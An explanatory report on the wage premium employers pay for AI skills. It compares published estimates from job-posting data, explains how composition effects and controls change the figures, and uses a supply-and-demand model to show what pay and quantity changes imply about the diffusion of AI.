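# Wage premiums for AI skills as an indicator for forecasting the spread of AI capabilities

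## What is a wage premium for AI skills, and why might a forecaster watch it?

An AI-skill wage premium is the percentage by which pay for jobs where employers want AI skills exceeds pay for other jobs. Economists have long estimated similar gaps for university degrees. They could do the same for AI skills once companies began collecting millions of online job advertisements, which often list both the specific skills an employer wants and the pay on offer. Official wage statistics seldom combine the two. Forecasters of AI already have test scores for AI systems and figures for investment in them. The premium would add a measure of how much more employers will pay for AI skills. Employers who offer extra pay for a skill presumably expect to benefit from it, and their offers are public within days.

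In an invented example, two insurance companies in Columbus, Ohio, each advertise for a marketing analyst with a bachelor's degree and three years of experience. The second company also wants someone who can build machine learning models of customer behavior. The first job pays $80,000 and the second $84,000, so the premium is $4,000 divided by $80,000, or 5 percent. Economists usually calculate the premium with logarithms and report it in log points, a unit for proportional differences. Here it is 100 × ln(84,000/80,000), or 4.9 log points. The difference between the two units grows with the premium, and 10 log points is about 10.5 percent.

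Real job postings rarely differ only in whether they ask for AI skills. The raw premium is the difference in average advertised pay between AI and non-AI postings, with few or no controls, so it also reflects other differences, such as those between a machine learning engineer in San Francisco and a cashier in Tulsa. The adjusted premium is the difference that remains after comparing postings that are similar in such things as occupation, industry, location, education and employer. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, provide an example of extensive adjustment. They regress the logarithm of posted hourly pay on a marker for whether a posting lists a newly emerged skill, with separate baselines for every employer, every occupation and every county in each year. The marker's coefficient then reflects pay differences between postings from the same employer in the same year,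 after accounting for what is usual for the occupation and county. They also hold constant the number of skills listed, since a long list may indicate a more demanding job.

The distinction matters most when the mix of AI jobs is changing. Suppose hospitals and schools begin to ask for AI skills in modestly paid jobs. Average pay in AI postings falls, and so does the raw premium, although no employer has cut an offer. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in which jobs are averaged.

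Even a heavily adjusted premium is still a correlation. An employer who asks for machine learning may also want a stronger analyst in ways the advertisement doesn't mention. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem for hiring, though not for pay. Recruiters judged computer-generated CVs for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, and the researchers varied which AI skills, if any, each CV listed. Listing AI skills raised the chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. Employers seem to want the skills themselves, but estimates of how much they would pay for them still have to come from the advertisements.

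### Builders and users

The term "AI skills" is used loosely for both AI-builder skills and AI-user skills. AI-builder skills, which some papers call "AI developer" skills, are skills for developing AI systems, such as machine learning engineering or fluency in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. AI-user skills are skills for applying finished AI tools in other work. For example, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found an American advertisement for a "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" and a German one for an HR manager who can use AI to raise efficiency.

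Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) complains that the usual counts lump together these two labor markets and a third group, workers whose tasks AI may change whether or not their employers ask for AI skills. The premium concerns only builders and users. A forecaster would interpret higher pay for people who train models quite differently from higher pay for accountants who can use a chatbot, and an average over both can hide a rise in either.

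### What a price could reveal

Capability is what the best AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Diffusion is the spread of a capability into use across firms, occupations and places. A system that can draft a sound contract adds to capability as soon as it exists, but diffusion happens when law firms start using it to draft their contracts, which may take years if clients or insurers object.

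A wage offer pays for work inside a particular firm, so it should respond more directly to diffusion than to capability. An employer with no plan to use a tool has no reason to pay extra for someone who can run it, however good the tool is. Any link to capability would be less direct, because it would depend on the expectations of people who know, or think they know, what AI systems will soon be able to do, chiefly at the laboratories that hire people to build them.

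Three hypotheses follow, and they need separate tests.

The adoption hypothesis is that the premium rises before firms take up AI. If a firm needs people who can install and run the technology before using much of it, pay in job offers should rise before adoption figures do. The scarcity of such workers makes this plausible. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) cites OECD figures that put workers with specialized AI skills at around 1 percent of the workforce, with skill shortages holding back adoption. But the order could easily be reversed if a firm buys the software, teaches its own staff and only later lists the skill in its job advertisements.

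The capability hypothesis is that the premium rises before a jump in what AI can do. Laboratories see their own systems before the public does. If they expect an advance that more engineers would help them reach or exploit, they may bid up the pay of AI builders before the public learns of it. Here too, the premium could instead rise after the jump, because a famous release may prompt other companies to hire.

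According to the commoditization hypothesis, a declining wage premium marks the point at which AI skills have become ordinary. A skill is commoditized when it becomes common or unnecessary and stops earning extra pay. Once most applicants can use an AI tool, or the tool has become so simple that using it takes no skill, an employer gains nothing by paying more for the ability to use it.

The adoption and capability hypotheses both treat the premium as a leading indicator, a measure that moves before the thing being forecast. The Conference Board's *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project* classifies American economic statistics as leading, coincident or lagging, according to whether their turning points have historically come before, with or after those of the economy as a whole. Its cautions also apply to AI. The lead time of its leading index has been irregular, and it calls false signals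 "inevitable." It counts a change of direction only if the change is large, lasting and broad, and the organization declines to endorse the popular rule that three consecutive falls signal a recession. By that standard, one good year for AI salaries before one wave of adoption would be weak evidence that the premium is a leading indicator.

### How an advertisement becomes data

Much of the research on the premium relies on data from one company, Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes a process that starts with spiders, programs that regularly visit job boards and company websites and copy the postings they find. Lightcast counts more than 220,000 current and historical sources, while Castaneda and colleagues give about 65,000 for the data they use.

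The same job often appears on several sites. A web crawler skips advertisements it has already collected from its own source, and software then compares job title, company and location across sources and treats matches within 60 days as one posting. Deduplication removes up to 80 percent of the advertisements. Because of the 60-day window, an advertisement that an employer ran every day for a year on different sites would still be counted six times, according to Lightcast.

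Software then extracts skills by scanning the text for phrases that match a taxonomy, a catalogue of more than 30,000 named skills. An earlier version of Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* explains that the software also recognizes abbreviations and old names, and uses the surrounding words to determine whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. The average posting yields 13 skills.

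Castaneda and colleagues drew a random sample of about ten million American job postings from 2018 to 2025. They count a posting as an AI job, whatever the employer's industry, if it mentions at least one of the 279 skills in the taxonomy's artificial intelligence and machine learning group. The same rule is used to calculate the posting share, which is the share of all job postings that ask for at least one AI skill. The rule includes marketing and finance jobs that now call for some AI skills, which a list of technical occupations would miss. The direction and general size of the results held when the researchers required two or three AI skills instead.

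CSET argues that the one-skill rule probably overstates the amount of real development work, because a single passing mention is enough. For a stricter test, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026) used a classifier built to pick out only builder jobs, based on about a thousand postings that CSET experts had labeled by hand according to the duties described. It found 331,445 builder jobs in the United States in 2025, about 0.8 percent of postings. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) puts the share of American postings that mention AI skills at 2.5 percent. If the builder jobs all fall inside that larger count, they make up roughly a third of it, and a premium computed under the one-skill rule is an average over jobs that mostly involve no building. Job titles don't reliably identify builder jobs either, since only 52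 percent of advertisements for data scientists since 2010 passed the stricter test.

A job advertisement can mention AI without asking for AI skills. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to state in their advertisements the expected pay and whether they use AI in hiring. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that the sectors where pay disclosure rose most were also among those with the largest gains in AI mentions. In a simple count of mentions, these notices would look like demand for AI skills. Lightcast's reading of context should catch some of them, but it is hard to know how many because, as CSET points out, vendors often don't disclose their methods and error rates.

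Revisions to the data also make it harder to test a forecast against the past. Every four weeks, Lightcast reclassifies its entire history with its latest software. When it added "Generative AI Agents" to the taxonomy in January 2025, it also tagged the skill in old postings. This keeps the series consistent, but a researcher who downloads the 2023 figures today gets different numbers from those available in 2023. PwC's *The Fearless Future* (2025), an edition of the accounting firm's yearly study of AI jobs, lists changes to how duplicates are removed and to the AI taxonomy, so a reader who compares editions can mistake a change in method for a trend.

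### What the advertisements leave out

Most job postings don't state pay. Only about 36 percent of the postings used by Castaneda and colleagues include a salary. The share is nearly the same for AI jobs (35.2 percent) and others (35.6 percent), which is somewhat reassuring, but the kinds of employers that disclose pay may still differ between the two groups. Disclosure also varies by country. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that 56 percent of British postings on its site include pay, against 12 percent of German ones. The best-paid jobs are especially likely to omit pay where the law allows it. Ontario exempts jobs paying more than $200,000 a year from its disclosure requirement, and senior AI builders probably earn in that range.

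Employers who state pay in job advertisements often give a range. In Indeed Hiring Lab's illustration, the typical range in Ontario in the first half of 2026 was $100,000 to $118,000. Koll and colleagues use the midpoint, which is sensible, but in this example pay could be up to $9,000 higher or lower within the range. They also note that posted pay is the employer's offer, not the wage finally agreed. They cite work by Hazell and Taska showing that Lightcast's posted wages closely track average pay for new hires in official surveys. This supports using the data as a guide to wages in general, but it is weaker evidence about the small group of AI specialists with the most room to bargain.

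Because the data record advertised salaries, they also mostly leave out bonuses and company shares. For an engineer who takes much of her pay in stock, the advertised salary may be less than half of her total pay.

The data also don't show whether the employer hired anyone. Some advertisements are for what CSET calls "ghost jobs," which the employer never means to fill, and others repeat an old HR template or mention AI to look modern. Postings also miss AI work that employers don't advertise. For example, a bank that trains 500 of its own analysts to use AI, or brings in a contractor to do the work, may have adopted AI more thoroughly than a rival with many AI vacancies. According to Lightcast documentation cited by Koll and colleagues, jobs that aren't posted online are often in small firms and union hiring halls. Still, Lightcast estimates that it has captured an average of 92.6 percent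 of American job openings since 2013.

Compensation surveys and payroll records show what employers actually pay, but generally not which skills they are paying for. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers about base pay, commissions and production bonuses, but leaves out overtime and other bonuses. The payroll records that employers file for unemployment insurance cover more. BLS notes that, under most state laws, the wages in these records include bonuses, stock options and severance pay. A payroll record can show that a software developer in Seattle received $90,000 in a quarter, but not whether she trains neural networks or maintains a hotel booking site.

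They are also slow. BLS receives preliminary individual wage records about six months after the quarter they cover, and final ones after about nine. Lightcast publishes job postings within 36 hours if they come from sites it visits daily. A premium that changed direction when adoption did would not strictly be a leading indicator, but a forecaster might still find it useful if it were available half a year before the payroll figures.

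## How large is the premium, and has it been rising?

Published estimates of the AI-skill wage premium range from about 1 percent to 62 percent, even though the five main studies all use Lightcast's job postings. PwC's *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026) reports the highest figure, with jobs asking for AI skills advertising 61.9 percent more pay in 2025 than other jobs in the same sector. Lightcast's *AI Skills Command 28% Salary Premium as Demand Shifts Beyond Tech Industry* (2025) puts the gap at 28 percent, or nearly $18,000 a year. Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany's *Skills or Degree?* (2024) estimates a 23 percent premium in the United Kingdom after allowing for education, experience, region, industry and broad type of job. Castaneda and colleagues found that the premium in the United States was almost 30 percent by the end of 2025. Koll and colleagues found premiums of about 9 percent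 for AI-builder skills and 4 percent for AI-user skills, and smaller ones in their strictest comparison.

With the exception of Lightcast's figure, the premium gets smaller as the comparison gets stricter:

| Study | Country and years | What the comparison holds constant | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcast | 1.3 billion postings, published 2025 | Nothing stated | 28% |
| PwC | 27 countries, 2025 | Sector | 62% |
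| Castaneda and colleagues | US, 2018–2022 | Industry, education, experience, state, year | About 25% (22 log points) |
| Castaneda and colleagues | US, 2023–2025 | The same | About 32% (28 log points) |
| Bone and colleagues | UK, 2018 to mid-2024 | Industry, education, experience, region, year, nine occupational groups | 26% (23 log points) |
| Koll and colleagues | US, 2020–2024 | Employer, detailed occupation and county, each by year; number of skills listed | Builders 9%, users 4% |
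| Koll and colleagues | US, 2020–2024 | The same, with a separate baseline for every combination of occupation, industry and county | Builders 6%, users 1% |

Some of these percentages differ from the published headline figures because both Bone and colleagues and Castaneda and colleagues report log points as percentages. The difference starts to matter for premiums this large. The "almost 30 percent" that Castaneda and colleagues report for late 2025 is a coefficient of nearly 0.3, which is closer to 35 percent.

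### How the mix of jobs inflates the raw premium

An invented labor market shows how a small premium within each job can turn into a very large raw premium. Suppose software jobs pay $120,000 and all other jobs pay $60,000, and that asking for AI skills adds exactly 5 percent in both. Software accounts for 80 percent of the advertisements that ask for AI skills but only 10 percent of the rest. Average pay is then:

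- in AI advertisements, 0.8 × $126,000 + 0.2 × $63,000 = $113,400
- in other advertisements, 0.1 × $120,000 + 0.9 × $60,000 = $66,000

Advertisements that ask for AI skills offer an average of $113,400, and the others offer $66,000, a raw premium of 72 percent. Most of this premium arises because so many of the AI advertisements are for higher-paying software jobs. Even if employers paid nothing extra for AI skills, these advertisements would average $108,000, or 64 percent more than the others. The true premium for AI skills is 5 percent, which compounds with that gap to give the raw premium (1.64 × 1.05 = 1.72).

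If demand for AI skills then spreads to other kinds of work and the software share of AI advertisements falls from 80 to 50 percent, average pay in those advertisements drops to $94,500 and the raw premium drops to 43 percent, even though no job's pay has changed. This error is a problem for forecasters because the raw premium in this example falls while AI is spreading to new employers.

PwC's 62 percent is open to the same problem. PwC divides the postings in each of 16 sectors into those with at least one AI skill and those with none, compares average advertised pay, and then averages across sectors. This removes pay differences between sectors such as banking and farming, but not between different jobs in the same bank. PwC describes the result as a comparison of similar workers, such as two lawyers of whom only one has AI skills. But the method doesn't match workers by occupation, and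 PwC acknowledges on the same page that the estimates don't control for education, experience or location. The premium ranges from 16 percent in government to 118 percent in consumer markets, which probably reflects differences in the jobs advertised more than in how highly employers value AI skills. A retailer's AI advertisements are likely to be for data scientists at head office, while most of its other advertisements are for shop and warehouse staff.

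### What the controls remove

In British job postings, even fairly crude controls reduce the premium by more than half. Bone and colleagues studied eleven million postings and report that AI jobs paid around 75 percent more than the average, or roughly £50,000 against a little under £30,000. In a regression on the 899,160 postings with usable pay data, controlling for year, region, industry, occupational group and experience cut the gap from 56 log points to 26, and adding education cut it to 23.

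Those controls still leave very different jobs in the same group. They divide the whole economy into nine occupational groups, so a teacher and a software engineer both count as professionals. AI jobs also demand more skills in general, with 15 or 16 listed in the average AI posting in the study and about five in the average British posting. Koll and colleagues hold the number of skills constant, but Bone and colleagues and Castaneda and colleagues do not, which probably explains part of the difference between their estimates.

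Koll and colleagues also add controls in stages, for every "new" skill, AI or not, meaning skills that hardly appeared in advertisements in 2010 and 2011. With separate baselines for each occupation, industry and county in each year, postings that list a new skill pay 6.3 log points more. Giving each employer its own baseline reduces this to 4.2, because companies that pay everyone well are also more likely to ask for new skills. The premium falls to 2.3 log points when they compare only postings in the same occupation, industry, county and year, and allow for each employer's pay level in that year.

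Separate baselines for occupation and location account for accountants earning more than clerks and Manhattan paying more than Buffalo, but only if Manhattan adds the same percentage to pay in both occupations. The strictest version drops this assumption by setting a separate baseline for each combination of occupation, location and industry, such as Manhattan accountants in a given industry. This leaves about 7.5 million of the 53 million postings with no other postings to compare them with.

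Moving to the strictest version lowers the AI builder premium from 8.8 to 5.7 log points and the AI user premium from 4.0 to 1.4, so builders keep about two-thirds of their premium and users about a third. Most of the apparent premium for using AI tools was therefore extra pay for working in the occupations, industries and places where employers ask for skill with those tools.

Two features of the method keep these numbers low. First, a posting that asks only for an AI skill already well established by 2010 counts as having no new skill, so it is in the comparison group and narrows the gap. Second, the regression estimates a separate premium for each kind of skill. A posting that lists a new builder skill, a new user skill and some other new skill, such as a cloud computing platform, would get all three premiums, which add up to 15.6 log points, or 17 percent, in the looser version. Real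 AI postings often combine skills this way, so the total extra pay in a typical builder posting is higher than the 9 percent for the builder skill alone.

The estimates also depend on which job postings are included. When Koll and colleagues keep only postings that state an exact wage instead of a range, their strictest estimate of the premium for new skills of any kind falls from 2.3 to 1.4 log points. It also falls when they exclude staffing agencies. They don't report either test for AI skills separately.

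Adding controls can remove wage effects that matter to a forecaster. If a company takes up AI, becomes more productive and raises everyone's pay, a baseline for each employer in each year absorbs the whole increase. If the company creates a better-paid type of job to do the AI work, the occupational baseline absorbs that too. The strict estimates measure only how much more an employer offers for the same job when it adds an AI skill to the requirements, which is the closest available measure of the skill's price. The looser estimates measure how well AI jobs pay, including pay differences that come from other features of those jobs.

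Other research supports a premium in the range that Koll and colleagues found. Castaneda and colleagues cite a British study by Garcia-Lazaro and others (2025) that found a premium of around 9 percent for AI and cybersecurity skills. They also cite an OECD study by Green and Lamby (2023) that found substantial premiums, and a study by Alekseeva and others (2021) that found significant premiums both within the same firm and within the same job title. This last study came out before ChatGPT, so the premium predates the boom in generative AI.

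Lightcast's 28 percent doesn't fit the pattern. Its announcement mentions no controls, yet the figure is less than half of PwC's and about the same as the adjusted American estimates. Lightcast may have made an adjustment it didn't state, or covered different countries and years. The figure also depends on how an AI job is defined. Fortune (2025) reports that the premium in Lightcast's data rises to 43 percent for postings with two or more AI skills. Requiring a second skill probably shifts the sample toward jobs that involve building AI systems, because an advertisement for a machine learning engineer will usually name several AI skills, while one for a marketing assistant may name only ChatGPT.

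### The American series since 2018

The best evidence on the trend comes from Castaneda and colleagues, who apply the same method and list of AI skills to eight years of American postings. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the posting share was between 1 and 1.5 percent and the adjusted premium fluctuated without a clear trend. Both rose afterward, and by the end of 2025 the posting share was nearly 3.5 percent and the premium was at its highest.

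Much of the early volatility in the premium could be noise. Of the paper's ten million postings, only about 11,000 from the five years through 2022 listed both AI skills and pay. If these were spread evenly, each quarter would have about 550, and the paper's standard errors imply that each quarterly estimate would be uncertain by roughly 2 log points. Two neighboring quarters could easily differ by that much with no change in the market. The three years after 2022 have about 34,000 such postings. The premium rose from about 22 log points in the first period to 28 in the second, which is much too large an increase to be chance.

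The rise in the measured premium could be a composition effect. The wage regressions control for industry, education, experience, state and year, but not occupation. The education and experience controls are also limited, because 46 percent of the postings list no education requirement and 55 percent list no experience requirement. If AI skills began to appear in postings for senior managers and consultants after 2022, the measured premium would rise even if pay for each job stayed the same.

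In the same paper, Castaneda and colleagues estimate the AI premium separately for jobs that advertise remote work, which allows a partial check on whether missing occupational controls inflate the overall figure. Over the whole period, the premium is 15 log points for remote jobs and 29 for the rest. They interpret the gap as AI workers accepting less pay in return for working from home. But remote jobs are mostly office jobs, so the non-AI jobs in that comparison are already more like AI jobs, and the premium would also be smaller there if missing controls were inflating the overall figure. Even among remote jobs, the premium rose from about 13 log points through 2022 to 17 afterward. This makes it less likely that the whole increase comes from comparing programmers with warehouse staff, although the mix of remote jobs may also have changed.

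The premium grew most at small and medium-sized firms. Before late 2022, it was about 15 to 20 percent at these firms, at large firms and at S&P 500 companies. It then rose in all three groups but approached 30 percent only at the small and medium-sized firms. The AI share of their job postings also roughly tripled, from about 1 percent to 3 percent, while the S&P 500's share rose from 2 or 3 percent to around 7 percent.

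This could mean that small companies had to outbid larger ones for workers they hadn't previously tried to hire. Castaneda and colleagues suggest another possibility, that an AI job differs more from a small firm's usual vacancies than from a large firm's. For example, a small accounting practice that advertises for its first machine learning engineer will show a large gap between that job's pay and its receptionist's. The definition of a small firm also matters, because the researchers classify employers by how many postings they had in the 2018 sample. A company that was tiny then but has since grown rapidly, as some well-funded AI start-ups presumably have, would still count as small.

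### Skill lists and pay-transparency laws

Changes to the list of skills that define an AI job can also change the measured premium. Bone and colleagues identified AI jobs with the 157 skills then in Lightcast's AI and machine learning category. When Castaneda and colleagues used the same category two years later, it had 279. The effect on the premium depends on which skills Lightcast adds. Adding a library for training neural networks brings in more postings for engineers and tends to raise average pay, while adding "prompt engineering" may bring in postings for office staff and lower it. Lightcast relabels its old postings whenever the list changes, so neither study's series has a break, but the premiums in the two studies are harder to compare.

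Even a fixed list of AI skills covers different jobs over time. No employer asked for ChatGPT skills in 2018. In 2024, according to Fortune, more than 66,000 job postings listed generative AI as a skill, nearly four times as many as the year before, and ChatGPT and prompt engineering were also among the most requested skills. AI-user skills earn less than AI-builder skills, so this shift should have lowered the average premium, but the premium rose in the American series. This is some evidence that pay did increase for at least some AI jobs, unless the new requests were concentrated in occupations that already paid well.

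Pay-transparency laws change which salaries researchers can see. Suppose an AI company advertises two jobs, one at $110,000 and one at $250,000, but publishes only the first salary. If a new law makes it publish both, the average visible salary rises to $180,000, although the company's offers haven't changed. The law would also reveal the salaries of well-paid lawyers and executives whose jobs don't require AI skills, which would lower the measured premium, so overall the premium could rise or fall.

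Koll and colleagues begin their wage analysis in 2020 because coverage of pay improved so much as pay-transparency laws spread. In the sample used by Castaneda and colleagues, the number of postings that state pay went from about 340,000 a year through 2022 to 600,000 a year afterward, and the premium rose over the same period. Controlling for state removes lasting pay differences between Colorado and Texas, but not the effect of a change in which Colorado jobs state their pay. A better test would follow only employers that published pay throughout.

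### PwC's yearly headlines

PwC's annual figures suggest much faster growth. The headline premium was 25 percent in the 2024 edition of its study, 56 percent in 2025 and 62 percent in 2026. The 2025 edition presents its figure as an increase from 25 percent the year before. If the two figures were comparable, pay in AI jobs would have risen by about a quarter relative to other jobs in a single year (1.56 / 1.25 ≈ 1.25).

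The increase in PwC's estimate of the AI wage premium, from 25 percent in 2024 to 56 percent the following year, compares two different measures. PwC's *2024 AI Jobs Barometer* (2024) gives the first figure as "up to" 25 percent. Its British press release, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposed sectors see a fivefold increase in the rate* (2024), shows that this was the premium in the United States, the highest of five countries. The premium was 14 percent in the United Kingdom, 11 in Canada, 7 in Singapore and 6 in Australia, so the simple average of the five was less than 13 percent. The 56 percent was an average across sectors in a larger international dataset.

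The method may have changed too. The 2024 press release gives premiums for individual occupations, such as 27 percent for British lawyers and 58 percent for database designers and administrators. The 2025 edition describes a comparison within occupations, with logistics managers as the example, but its chart is broken down by sector. By 2026 the stated method is clearly a comparison of sector averages.

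The 2025 and 2026 editions are fairer to compare, since both report an average across sectors. PwC now gives the earlier figure as 57 percent, revised from 56. The increase from 57 to 62 percent means that pay in AI jobs rose by about 3 percent relative to other jobs. During that year, AI postings worldwide rose by 69 percent and all postings by 9 percent, so the mix of AI jobs could easily have changed. In the invented labor market above, raising the software share of AI advertisements from 63 to 70 percent raises the raw premium from 56 to 62 percent.

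The mix of countries could have a similar effect. The appendix to PwC's *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026) lists more than a billion postings from 27 countries, about 41 percent of them American. It explains how PwC measured AI exposure, skill change and productivity, but not how the premium combines salaries from India, Switzerland and the United States. If PwC pooled them, the measured premium would be higher if AI jobs simply made up a larger share of postings in rich countries than in poorer ones.

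PwC's UK figure is the strangest. Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* (2026), an article by a payroll software company about PwC's results, reports that the premium rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 34.2 percent in 2025. If this reflected pay changes in the same jobs, average pay in AI jobs would have risen about 21 percent relative to pay in other jobs within a year.

A change in the mix of AI jobs explains the rise much more easily. British postings for AI specialists increased from about 112,000 to 179,954 over the same period. If 112,000 of the 2025 postings still carried the old premium of 11 percent, the other 68,000 would need to pay about 72 percent more than non-AI jobs to produce the new average. That is close to the raw gap of around 75 percent that Bone and colleagues found for British AI jobs in general. A recovery in hiring for ordinary, well-paid AI jobs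 could therefore have tripled the premium by itself.

The starting point is also doubtful. PwC's premiums of 11 percent for 2024 and 14 percent in the previous edition are lower than the 23 percent that Bone and colleagues found after several adjustments, using British postings from the same vendor. PwC used fewer controls, so its figures should normally be higher. The two teams may have defined AI jobs or averaged salaries differently, but in that case a forecaster can learn little about the market from a sudden return to a more plausible level. In Bone and colleagues' data, average pay in AI postings slipped between early 2022 and mid-2023, during a wave of layoffs at technology companies.

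### What employers report paying

Surveys of employers point to a smaller premium. The pay-data company Payscale surveyed 3,413 organizations between October and December 2025 for its *Compensation Best Practices Report* (2026). As CBS News reported in *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium*, more than 60 percent had updated their job listings to seek people with AI skills, but 55 percent offered no premium, bonus or equity for those skills. Only 14 percent offered higher base pay, 10 percent bonuses and 9 percent other long-term incentives.

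These answers are compatible with the job postings because the survey measures something different. A company that pays its machine learning engineers $180,000 and its clerks $45,000 can truthfully say it pays nothing extra for AI skills, since both groups earn the going rate for their work, but a raw comparison of its postings would show a premium of 300 percent. Payscale's question is closer to what Koll and colleagues measure in their strictest comparison. If the 14 percent of employers that raise base pay did so by 10 percent and the others paid nothing extra, the average premium would be 1.4 percent, about the same as the strict estimate for AI-user skills. The match is partly luck, since the 10 percent is an assumption and the survey counts employers, not jobs. But it shows that postings can yield a small positive premium even when a large majority of employers pay nothing extra.

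The 10 percent looks reasonable in light of *Only Modest Pay Bumps for AI Skills*, a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry. More than 4,000 companies in 133 countries reported offering an average of 10 percent above the market rate for AI roles, with a range of 5 to 15 percent. For builders, the *2026 Merit Cycle Report* from Pave, which also sells pay data, found that AI and machine learning engineers earn 19 percent more than their peers in research and development, about twice the builder premium that Koll and colleagues estimated. Pave compares AI engineers with other technical staff, which avoids the worst composition effects, but the AI engineers could still be more senior or work for companies that pay better.

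### Which level and trend to believe

The estimates by Koll and colleagues, roughly 6 to 9 percent for builders and 1 to 4 percent for users, are the best starting point for forecasters who want the price of an AI skill. They come from by far the most similar pairs of jobs, and the employer surveys are reasonably consistent with them. The adjusted figures of 25 to 35 percent are better read as how much more AI jobs pay than other jobs in the same industry with similar formal requirements. PwC's 62 percent mostly reflects which jobs ask for AI skills, so it is unsuitable as a price in a forecast.

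The premium has probably risen in the United States since 2022, by roughly 4 to 6 log points between the periods before and after ChatGPT. This estimate comes from one research team's series, which has no occupational controls and covers a time when far more employers began to publish pay. The much steeper rise in PwC's headlines deserves little weight. Koll and colleagues pool the years 2020 to 2024 into a single estimate, so it can't show whether the premium rose over that period. Repeating their comparison for each year, with a fixed skill list, would show whether employers have been raising their offers for the same work.

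## What makes a skill premium rise or fall?

The premium is a price, so it depends on supply as well as demand. In the United States it has probably risen by 4 to 6 log points since ChatGPT's release, but that figure alone doesn't show how much more employers want AI skills. Demand may have grown a lot while workers learned the skills almost as fast, or it may have grown only a little while few more workers learned them.

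A model with two equations separates these cases. The first equation describes employers. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, used it to study the pay of American college graduates relative to high school graduates. For AI skills it becomes:

p = (D − q) / σ

- p is the log premium, the natural logarithm of AI-skilled workers' pay divided by other workers' pay. A p of 0.12 is 12 log points.
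- q is the logarithm of the number of AI-skilled workers divided by the number of other workers.
- D is demand. It equals the q that employers would choose if both groups cost the same.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers replace one group with the other when relative pay changes. If σ is 2 and AI-skilled workers become 1 percent more expensive, employers reduce their relative number by about 2 percent.

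The second equation describes workers:

q = s + εp

- s is the supply shift, the q that workers would offer if there were no premium. It rises if universities train more engineers or a government admits more of them.
- ε is the supply elasticity, which measures how strongly the number of workers offering the skill responds to a rise in its relative pay.

Putting the second equation into the first gives σp = D − s − εp, and collecting the terms in p gives:

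p = (D − s) / (σ + ε)

The premium therefore rises when demand grows by more than the supply shift. It rises less if employers can easily use other workers instead (a high σ) or if other workers can easily learn the skill (a high ε).

Suppose that σ is 2, s doesn't change and demand rises by 0.30. The result depends on how hard the skill is to acquire:

- If it takes years of study and ε is 0.5, the premium rises by 0.30 / 2.5 = 0.12 and quantity by 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06.
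- If it takes a few weekends and ε is 8, the premium rises by 0.30 / 10 = 0.03 and quantity by 8 × 0.03 = 0.24.

The same surge in demand raises the premium four times as much in the first case as in the second. A forecaster who watched only pay would wrongly conclude that demand for AI skills had barely grown in the second case.

*Pathways to Adjustment* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2013) compares the booms in demand for computer scientists and electrical engineers in the 1970s and the 1990s. The later boom changed employment relatively more and wages less, because by then there were more skilled workers abroad and more immigration.

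Rearranging the first equation recovers demand from the two things a forecaster can observe:

D = σp + q

The demand increase is 2 × 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.30 in the first case and 2 × 0.03 + 0.24 = 0.30 in the second. The calculation requires σ but not ε, and a wrong σ causes a larger error when the premium has changed more. Assuming a σ of 4 instead of 2 would give an estimated demand increase of 0.54 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

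Even for college graduates, σ is uncertain. Katz and Murphy estimated it at about 1.41, and their standard error implies a range of roughly 1 to 2.4. They were skeptical of their estimate because it rested on only 25 yearly observations, each closely related to the last, so they also tried values of 0.5 and 4. Demand for graduates appeared to grow steadily from 1963 to 1987 with the low value, but to slow in the 1970s and accelerate sharply in the 1980s with the high one. The value of 2 used here for AI skills is an assumption, so any estimate of demand based on it should include a range.

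### Reading pay and quantity together

A forecaster can infer something about demand or supply from whether p and q rise or fall, without knowing either elasticity. The shift in demand equals σ times the change in p, plus the change in q. The shift in supply equals the change in q, minus ε times the change in p. If p and q both rise, demand must have grown, and if both fall, demand must have shrunk. If p falls while q rises, supply must have grown, and if p rises while q falls, supply must have shrunk.

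| Premium | Relative number of AI-skilled workers | What must have happened | Likely meaning for diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Demand rose | AI is spreading to more work, and employers are paying more to staff it |
| Up | Down | Supply shrank | A shortage of workers may be holding diffusion back |
| Down | Up | Supply grew | Cheaper skills make it easier for AI to spread |
| Down | Down | Demand fell | Firms are retreating from AI, or using it without AI-skilled staff |

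When the premium and the quantity move in opposite directions, demand could have risen or fallen. Suppose demand rises by 0.30 as before, with σ at 2 and ε at 0.5, but new training courses also shift supply outward by 0.50. Quantity then rises by 0.46, and the premium falls by 0.08 (8 log points) even though demand rose.

The pay of American college graduates fell by about 11 log points relative to that of high school graduates between 1971 and 1979, then rose by about 12 by 1987. Katz and Murphy's index of demand, based on which industries and occupations were growing, rose by about 10 percent in each period, although they thought it overstated growth in the 1970s and understated it in the 1980s. The bigger difference was in the supply of graduates, which grew unusually fast in the 1970s and more slowly afterward. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz,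 2020) concludes that this supply and demand framework explains American wage changes across the twentieth century remarkably well, but needs additions to account for more recent ones.

Supply can also grow without anyone taking a course. In a model by Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), generative AI reduces the expertise needed to enter an occupation, which enlarges the pool of possible workers. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) summarizes research in which the premium for new kinds of work fades as expertise spreads through the workforce.

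The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because D is demand for AI-skilled workers, not for AI. A hospital may stop needing its data scientists because it dropped a failed machine learning project, or because it replaced them with a finished product that any nurse can run. In both cases the premium and the number of AI-skilled workers would fall, though in the second the hospital may be using AI more than ever. Only a direct measure of AI use could distinguish the two cases.

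### The American figures since 2022

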